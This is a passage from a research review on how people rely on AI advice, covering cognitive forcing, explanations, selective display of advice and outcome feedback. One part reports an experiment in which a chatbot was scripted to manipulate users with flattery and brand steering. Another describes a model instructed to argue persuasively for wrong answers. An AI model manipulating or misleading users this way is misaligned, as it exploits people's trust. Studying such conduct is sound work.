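Participants were fairly discerning in all three groups, and neither kind of explanation clearly changed that. People without an explanation opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% to 57% for those who had one. The explanations seem to have saved some reading without making people more likely to accept wrong verdicts.

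The documents are a plausible reason for the large gaps, and participants named them as their most useful source of information. But every group had access to them, so the experiment can't show how much they helped. Participants also never had to replace a verdict they doubted with one of their own.

Warren and colleagues chose the claims so that the AI's displayed certainty was unrelated to whether its verdict was right. Participants had the evidence in front of them, but the displayed certainty still influenced which verdicts they accepted. They used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty.

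## Changing when people see the advice

Confidence figures and explanations help only if people stop to think about them, and often they don't. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) explains this with a common distinction in psychology between fast thinking, which relies on habit and rules of thumb, and slow thinking, which takes effort. Judging each recommendation on its merits takes slow thinking, so people tend to form a general opinion of the AI, such as "it's usually right", and follow that instead. An explanation may then do little except make the AI seem more competent.

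If people skip the explanation that comes with advice, improving it won't help much unless something makes them read it. Cognitive forcing changes the procedure to make people think before they accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgments.

Forcing could make people better at telling right advice from wrong, or it could just make them reject more of both. Over-reliance falls either way. Suppose an algorithm is right in 80 of 100 yes/no cases, and forcing cuts the share of wrong advice that people accept from 70% to 45%:

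| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before forcing** | 90% | 70% | 78% |
| **People become more suspicious** | 75% | 45% | 71% |
| **People become more discerning** | 88% | 45% | 81% |

The suspicious people spot errors hardly any better than before (d′ is about 0.8 in both cases), and their accuracy falls by 7 points. The discerning people have a d′ of about 1.3. With an 80%-accurate algorithm, right advice is four times as common as wrong advice, so forcing raises accuracy only if it cuts acceptance of wrong advice by more than four points for every point it cuts acceptance of right advice.

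### Deciding first, waiting or asking

Buçinca and colleagues showed photographs of meals to 199 online workers, who had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared at once. The researchers compared these with three forcing procedures:

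- **Decide first:** people gave an answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their mind.
- **Wait:** the screen said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image.
- **Ask:** people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The three procedures had similar effects, so the table combines them. It covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove. The last row is calculated from the others.

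| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted the AI's wrong choice** | – | 64% | 48% |
| **Accuracy when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Accuracy over all meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Accuracy when the AI was right** | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance but barely changed accuracy across all meals. Accuracy rose 19 points on meals where the AI was wrong and fell about 5 points on meals where it was right, which were three times as common. People still scored far below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the AI's choice of ingredient.

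Even so, forcing seems to have done more than make people suspicious. If it had only made them ignore the AI on a random share of the meals, they would have had to ignore it about 46% of the time to reach 27% accuracy when the AI was wrong. Their accuracy over all meals would then have fallen to about 50%. They scored 57%, so they must have been somewhat selective about which advice to use. This is a rough calculation from averages with sizeable margins of error, but the figures for the complete task, including the replacement, support the same conclusion.

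Participants rated the forcing procedures as more complex than the ordinary designs (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also reported slightly less trust in the system and slightly less desire to use it, though chance could explain those differences. Across all the designs that used AI, people who liked and trusted the system less did better when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues warn that users may resist the procedures that protect them best.

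The researchers also measured "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys effortful thought, and split participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the higher-scoring half and from 3% to 6% in the lower-scoring half. Only the first increase was statistically significant, and Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helps people who like to think hard. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites this result as one reason to consider need for cognition when tailoring AI support to users.

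But the evidence for that difference is thin. On the choice of ingredient alone, the two groups gained 21 and 17 points when the AI was wrong. Over all meals, neither group's accuracy clearly changed. The people who enjoy effortful thought were also the ones who trusted and liked the forcing procedures less than the ordinary designs.

### Later tests of forcing

Shrika Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing procedures with 373 people who made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. According to a summary by Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, none of the procedures reduced the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Bias may be especially hard to catch by thinking longer about a case, because any single biased recommendation can look reasonable and the pattern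 shows up only across many cases.

Changing the form of the advice did more in an earlier experiment on similar decisions, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022). 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read summaries of calls to an imaginary crisis hotline and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers randomly varied the race and religion of the man in crisis. Biased recommendations swayed both groups, but descriptive flags, which did not tell them what to do, had no such effect. People who aren't swayed by a biased flag might not be swayed by a correct one either, so this result doesn't show that flags help people tell good advice from bad.

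Forcing has also had mixed results with longer AI output. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind one of the steps. A second group had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

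No forcing procedure differed clearly from the control on over-reliance, under-reliance or accuracy. The group that answered the question about assumptions had the lowest rates of both over-reliance and under-reliance, as would be expected from better discernment. But its over-reliance was clearly lower only than that of the what-if group, which had the highest rate. Ghosh and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively.

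A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, reverses the order of the groups in the raw data, with accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group and 52% for the control. It also shows people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, while the raw data show them doing worse. The researchers may therefore have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers in this analysis. The assumptions question helped if they did, but did harm if they didn't. Participants' ratings don't settle which is true, because those who answered both questions rated the procedure as the most helpful, although it had no clear benefit.

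Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested forcing as a defence against manipulation. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to steer them, for instance by flattering them or favouring particular brands. Without a warning, participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. They followed 53.7% when a warning appeared at the moment of manipulation. When they also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not clearly different from either other figure. Briefing people about manipulation beforehand didn't clearly help, with or without forcing.

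The plain warning may have made people warier of the chatbot in general. Participants could flag messages they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and those who saw the warnings didn't report noticing more manipulation. The reported compliance rates cover only manipulative recommendations, so they don't show whether people would have rejected honest ones too.

Another approach is to show part of the reasoning behind an answer and let people work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), Sander de Jong and colleagues tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one. According to a summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions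 compared with no explanation, but full ones worked better. This fits the earlier maze experiments, in which explanations helped when they made an answer quick to check, since withholding part of the explanation makes checking harder in tasks like these.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes the more basic objection that most forcing procedures interrupt people and then explain only the machine's choice. People who stop to think may still lack the information they need to assess the other options.

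*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) points out that almost all of this evidence comes from single sessions. Computer users stop noticing repeated security warnings, and something similar could happen to a doctor who has to answer the same question before every diagnosis.

### Whether the person or the AI goes first

Asking for a decision before showing the advice is the easiest forcing procedure to add to real work. It also lets people form an opinion before the AI can influence it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. They examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from an AI the company was considering using. One group saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other recorded a provisional diagnosis before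 seeing the output and could then revise it.

The radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely changed their provisional diagnoses. By the test applied to the other procedures, deciding first made them reject more advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who saw its output from the start made better diagnoses, but only slightly, because they also accepted more of its errors. The order made very little difference for critical or life-threatening findings, perhaps because the radiologists checked these carefully either way.

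Deciding first didn't make the work take longer, but it made these radiologists less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. They may have been more inclined to defend an answer they had already committed to. Disagreeing with a good AI is a sensible reason to get a second opinion, so a hospital that adopts this procedure might want to require one in such cases.

The study was small, and the researchers chose X-rays on which experts had disagreed. But doctors in Everett and colleagues' GPT-4 trial also did no better when they answered before the AI did, and deciding first did little to improve people's discernment in the re-arrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed.

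### Showing advice only where it helps

All these procedures interrupt people in every case, including the many where the advice is right. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. An organisation could also withhold the advice in some cases, as the best policy for X-rays did when the AI's confidence was low.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) supports withholding advice when a model is unreliable. People judged cases in which the model was right half the time, no better than chance. They were right 58.4% of the time when they received no information from the model, and 61.9% when they learned only that it had deferred to them. Across all versions of the display, showing the model's prediction lowered their accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. People may have looked harder when they knew the model had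 deferred, and copied its wrong answers when they saw its predictions.

Withholding all low-confidence advice isn't necessarily the best rule, though. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, define the value of showing advice in a given kind of case as

error rate without the advice − error rate with the advice.

They prove that, if an organisation can show advice in only a limited share of cases, it should choose those with the highest value and never show advice where the value is negative. This depends on how people use the advice, and the algorithm's accuracy alone doesn't determine it. Suppose there are equal numbers of three kinds of case:

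| | Algorithm alone | Person alone | Person with advice | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Routine** | 95% | 80% | 90% | +10 points |
| **Obscure** | 70% | 50% | 62% | +12 points |
| **Familiar** | 75% | 85% | 80% | −5 points |

Average accuracy is 72% if people never see the advice, 77% if they always see it, and 79% if they see it only in the routine and obscure cases. If the organisation could show it for only one kind of case, it should choose the obscure ones. Although the algorithm is least accurate in those cases, they are also where people need the most help.

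To find these values, an organisation has to know how well people decide with and without advice in each kind of case. Giacchetta and colleagues give each case to at least two people, one who sees the advice and one who doesn't, and compare their decisions with the right answer. The two groups need to be similar. The resulting rule suits their average member but may be wrong for someone unusually skilled or trusting.

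An average error rate can also hide opposite effects. Advice about suspicious emails might help people recognise fraud but make them reject more legitimate messages. Giacchetta and colleagues therefore estimate people's error rate separately for each possible correct answer, then weight each rate by how likely that answer is in the case at hand.

Bad estimates can make a selective rule worse than never showing advice, because it may show the advice in exactly the cases where it does harm. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that the increase in the error rate can't exceed

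√(share of cases with advice) × typical error in the estimated values − minimum estimated value for showing advice × share of cases with advice,

where the typical error is the root mean square. If a rule shows advice in a quarter of cases, its estimates are typically off by 10 points, and it shows advice whenever the estimated value is above zero, the loss is at most 5 points. Setting the minimum at 5 points instead, with the same share of cases, lowers this limit to 3.75.

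Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) also address which cases people should see advice on in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, which includes an experiment on fact-checking. They use a sufficient-statistic approach, which means looking for a few measurable quantities that are enough to choose a policy. This doesn't require a full model of how people respond to advice, so it could work even if nobody knows whether people double-count evidence, distrust the algorithm or stop paying attention. Gali Noti and Yiling Chen have also studied how an algorithm can learn when to advise.

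People could also choose when to see advice, as in the "ask" procedure. Giacchetta and colleagues compared this with their learned rule in two experiments. The rule did better than letting people choose, or about equally well, depending on the task. Its advantage might have been larger if people had followed the advice more. A simulation in which the algorithm's prediction replaced the person's answer whenever the person saw the prediction suggests that people followed advice less when it appeared automatically than when they had asked for it.

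These methods assume that a person's decision in one case depends only on what she sees in that case. But like the radiologists under the X-ray policy, she may draw conclusions from getting no advice. She could take a blank screen as a sign that the case is hard, or that people in her position usually do well alone. Either way, she may start to decide differently from the people whose decisions the organisation used to set the rule. The organisation would then have to measure the values again.

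## Feedback and training

Changing when people see advice doesn't teach them anything about the algorithm. If they could learn when it errs, they might need fewer interruptions. They could learn from outcome feedback (being told the right answer afterwards) or from training before they use the algorithm.

### What there is to learn

A person needs to know how accurate the algorithm is overall, what kinds of cases it fails on, and how much its information overlaps with hers. She can learn its overall accuracy fairly quickly. In 50 cases, an algorithm that is right 90% of the time will make about five errors, usually between two and nine, while one that is right 70% of the time will make about 15. If she learns every outcome, she can probably tell the two apart after 50 cases.

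But she has only those five errors to work out where the algorithm fails. Suppose she remembers 20 yes/no facts about each case, such as the patient's sex, and each is true of half the cases and unrelated to the errors. There is still a 72% chance that all five errors match on at least one of these facts. She might then wrongly conclude that the algorithm fails only on women. Real patterns are also easy to miss. If half the errors come from a kind of case that makes up a tenth of her work, she will see about five such cases, and the algorithm will get two or three of them wrong.

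The overlap between her errors and the algorithm's is even harder to estimate. If she is right 80% of the time on her own, both will be wrong in about one of the 50 cases when their errors are unrelated, and in two or three when she shares half of the algorithm's errors. Chance can easily produce that difference. She also can't count shared errors unless she forms her own opinion before seeing the advice.

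### Studies with and without feedback

Most experiments give people little chance to learn any of this. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026, first released in December 2025) reexamined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and recorded whether participants received outcome feedback. Participants received it in only ten of the papers, which account for 98 of the 370 comparisons. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases.

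The table uses Hedges' g, the same scale as the original meta-analysis. A negative number means that people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **All studies** | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| **Studies with AI explanations** | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Across all studies, the estimated difference between feedback and no feedback is 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69). This is weak evidence that feedback matters, since the data are only about 2.4 times as likely if it does as if it doesn't. Among studies with explanations, the difference is 0.60 (0 to 0.94), and the data are 21 times as likely if feedback matters. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to check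 how reliable the AI is.

This is plausible, but the comparison can't show that feedback caused the better results. None of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so those with feedback may also have had easier tasks, better-matched AI or more motivated participants. The 24 results with both feedback and explanations come from just four studies. One is Gagan Bansal's 2021 experiment, in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants on the law-school questions. Working together can improve accuracy a lot when people and AI are similarly accurate, with or without feedback, and explanations did not increase the improvement in this experiment.

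Berger and colleagues checked whether the other study characteristics in the original meta-analysis could explain the result. Adding them to the analysis one at a time did not change the direction of the effects, but this can't rule out unrecorded characteristics or several acting together. The estimates are probably somewhat too large because they are conditional, meaning that they leave out the statistical models in which there is no effect. However, most studies reported only average accuracy over all cases, which would understate people's final accuracy if they improved along the way.

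*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis of mostly newer studies, again found that people performed better with AI than alone, but that the combination did not outperform the better of the two working alone. Explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone, but this may be because people accepted more advice, not because they learned when to reject it.

### Experiments that vary feedback

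When researchers vary feedback, people seem to learn how good the adviser is overall, but not when it is wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue for the right answer in all of the first four chats with some students, and for the wrong answer in all four with others. In the fifth chat, they had it disagree with every student.

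In the third of their experiments, the researchers randomly chose which students learned the right answer after each chat. The fifth question was one that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, so everyone the model persuaded gave up a right answer:

| | Model right in the first four chats | Model wrong in the first four chats |
|---|---|---|
| **Feedback** | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
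| **No feedback** | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

Without feedback, students trusted the two models about equally, since chance could explain the 10-point difference. With feedback, they trusted the reliable model much more than the unreliable one. But feedback also made students with the reliable model more likely to follow it on the one question it got wrong, which came after four correct answers. Trusting a model with that record may well be sensible, but it is different from judging whether a particular piece of advice is right.

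An earlier experiment in the same paper asked students a fifth question whose answer they were unsure of. Even with feedback, a model that had been wrong all four times persuaded 61% of them. When a question has only two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because one can pick the other answer. But students had at most four chats in which to notice this, and few real systems are wrong every time.

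The students were better at telling right arguments from wrong ones when they knew something about the question. In the first chat, before the model had any record, they discussed questions they had felt confident about. Across the first two experiments, the model changed the minds of 84% of students when it argued for the right answer and 57% when it argued for the wrong one. On questions students were unsure about, it was as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. Their knowledge of the subject seems to have protected them better than anything they learned about the model. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found no overall learning in an experiment without feedback.

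Feedback can mislead people when outcomes depend partly on luck. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in which 1,511 people estimated how likely couples were to want a second date after speed dating, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's. The researchers randomly assigned both feedback and explanations. Feedback increased the weight people gave to the AI's estimates, while explanations had no reliable effect on it. Neither improved accuracy much.

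The researchers looked for reasons why more trust brought so little improvement. People with feedback sometimes moved their guesses past the AI's estimate and sometimes away from it. If someone had followed the AI and its estimate turned out to be further from the outcome than her first guess, she trusted it much less on later couples and often moved in the opposite direction. This is a poor way to learn, because a single outcome can make the worse estimate look better. If the AI correctly gives a couple a 30% chance of wanting a second date and she first guesses 45%, her guess will look better in the three cases out of ten when such a couple does want one. She would have to compare their estimates over many couples to find out whose were better, and she saw only ten after the practice rounds.

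### Learning a pattern of errors

People can learn where an algorithm fails if the pattern is simple and they see every outcome. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Workers could not judge the objects on their own. They could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if right and cost 16 if wrong, or press a button to have the answer computed, which earned nothing. They could do well only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

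One worker's algorithm, Marvin, was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. The worker first learned to reject Marvin's answers about small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, learned to reject those too, and made another mistake on a red one. Eventually the worker realised that colour didn't matter. The rule had only two parts and no exceptions, but it took a long time to learn, with most of the mistakes coming before about round 45.

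Workers earned less when the rule was more complicated (for example, "red squares and small circles") or when the objects had more features. Exceptions also made learning harder. When Marvin was wrong about only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule, and never about the others, workers still improved. When it was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, workers barely improved, and only about half of them made the best choice in a given round.

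That last result may reflect the payments as much as learning. Accepting an answer about an object outside the rule earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, so workers who rejected everything gave up little. On the other hand, Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones, which makes learning look easier than it was.

The game was also much easier than most real work. Patterns in real errors usually have exceptions in both directions, and a real case has many more features than size, shape and colour. In the dot experiment by Li and Steyvers, people learned to use an AI's confidence figures within 50 trials, but the AI was wrong half the time, so they had about 25 errors to learn from.

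### Teaching people where the algorithm fails

An organisation can collect far more errors than any one person will see. To have a good chance of detecting that one kind of case has a 20% error rate and another has 10%, it needs the outcomes of about 200 cases of each. One doctor might take years to see that many, but a hospital could get them from its records and teach new staff what it finds.

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) developed a way to choose the examples for such a course. They assume that a person treats a new case like similar cases she has learned from, and relies on what she already believed if there are none. Their method adds one example at a time, picking the one that would most reduce her errors if she applied its lesson to similar cases. For each example, she answers a question, sees the right answer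 and the AI's, compares two contrasting cases, and writes down a rule for when to rely on the AI.

In one study, 50 online workers answered questions about short passages with a simulated AI that was always right on some topics, such as music or football, and always wrong on others. After nine examples, 25 workers had written accurate rules for when the AI was right. Others wrote rules that were irrelevant or too broad, such as "AI is good at people".

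The trained workers scored 58.2 out of 100 for matching the right answers, and an untrained group scored 57.6. Only the untrained group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, so the experiment can't show how much the training helped, only that it roughly made up for not seeing the answer. Workers with accurate rules scored about nine points higher than those without, but the rules may not explain the gap, because people who are good at spotting a pattern may also be good at answering questions. Even workers with accurate rules often failed to follow them.

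Mozannar's later work, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), gave people the rules instead of asking them to write their own. An algorithm finds groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI wrongly, and a language model describes each group, for example as uncongested highways at night. People then practise on a case from each group, see whether they and the AI were right, and read the rule. The researchers tested this on two tasks, with about 50 people in each group:

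| | People alone | AI alone | With AI, no training | With AI, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs** | 78.5% | 79.0% | 77.2% | 82.6% |
| **Multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5** | 52.8% | 72.9% | 75.0% | 74.4% |

With the photographs, training raised accuracy by 5.4 points (p = 0.042), above that of either people or the AI alone. This is the best evidence here that training can improve discernment, though practice with the right answers may also have made people better at spotting traffic lights. A third group practised on examples chosen by another method, without the rules, and reached 80.4%. That was not clearly better than no training or clearly worse than the full course, so the rules may not explain the improvement.

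Training made no difference on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers point out that GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed uncertainty, which may already have helped people see when to doubt its answers. People also had much less knowledge than the AI about these questions, so when they rejected an answer they had little basis for choosing another. Showing the advice on when to rely on the AI beside each case, instead of teaching it beforehand, did not help with either task.

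Developers can also give users written descriptions of how an AI performs on different groups of cases, as *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes. They first have to find the weak spots through testing, and users may need to learn new descriptions after every update. Bansal and colleagues describe related experiments in which a more accurate version of an AI made people's decisions worse, because it introduced errors in cases where they had learned to trust it.

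No experiment seems to have taught people to allow for information they share with an algorithm. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* comes closest, with a procedure for adjusting the algorithm's forecast only for information the algorithm lacks. This avoids counting shared information twice but doesn't teach people to recognise when they are doing so.

Feedback could teach people a simpler fact, how often they and the algorithm are right when they agree. Consider again a person who is right 80% of the time and an algorithm that is right 90% of the time, now on yes/no questions. When they agree, they are right 97% of the time if their errors are unrelated, 94% if she shares half of the algorithm's errors, and 89% if she shares all of them. Someone who knew this figure for her own work would not need to estimate how much her errors overlap with the algorithm's.

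### Professionals and longer periods

Professional training may help people reject wrong advice without making them more willing to accept right advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task in which people answered, saw advice and could then change their answer. Cadets switched to wrong advice less often (3.9% against 9.0%) but were no more willing to accept right advice. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, so training may not be the reason.

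Almost no studies have tested whether people who learn when to reject an algorithm's advice can still do so weeks later. The few longer studies that de Jong describes mainly track trust or people's own skills. In one field study, logistics professionals came to trust an AI more over time even though they knew it was imperfect. Their growing trust could reflect good judgment or habit, and the same is true of the radiologists' decision to reject fewer of an AI's flags in its second year.

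People may also learn the task from an AI without learning anything about its errors. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians used a language model that warned them of possible mistakes, and over time they made fewer of these mistakes even before a warning appeared. This is good for patients, but if clinicians come to check for the same things as the model, they may become less likely to notice what it misses.

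People can become worse at making judgments on their own after getting help from an AI. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people over four weeks as they judged whether news was true. They were about 21 points more accurate with the AI's help than before it. But when they judged new items without help after using the AI, they were 15.3 points less accurate in week four than at the start. If people's own judgment gets worse, they will find it harder to catch an AI's mistakes.

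### Why feedback is scarce at work

Participants in these experiments learned the right answer within seconds. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) instead gave participants no feedback, because professionals often get it much later or not at all. Jones and colleagues add that people mostly ask language models about things they don't already know, so errors are hard for them to notice. Financial or career advice can take years to prove right or wrong, and by then many other things will have affected the result. Some questions, such as how to handle a quarrel, never get a definite answer.

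Learning from a late result is even harder when several systems gave advice. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) tested this with a game in which several AI advisers made recommendations at each decision, and found that players were biased in which advisers they blamed for errors.

Officials often see outcomes for only some of their decisions, which is the selective labels problem again. A loan officer who puts too much trust in an algorithm's recommendations to lend will eventually see the defaults and can correct her mistake. But if she loses trust in those recommendations after one restaurant defaults, and then refuses every restaurant, she will never see the ones that would have repaid, so nothing will show her that she overreacted.

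One bad outcome can therefore have a lasting effect, especially if people lose confidence in an algorithm as readily as Dietvorst and colleagues found. In the speed-dating study, people saw the outcomes whatever they decided, so anyone who had overreacted could discover it. The loan officer can discover it only if her bank sometimes lends to restaurants that she would refuse.
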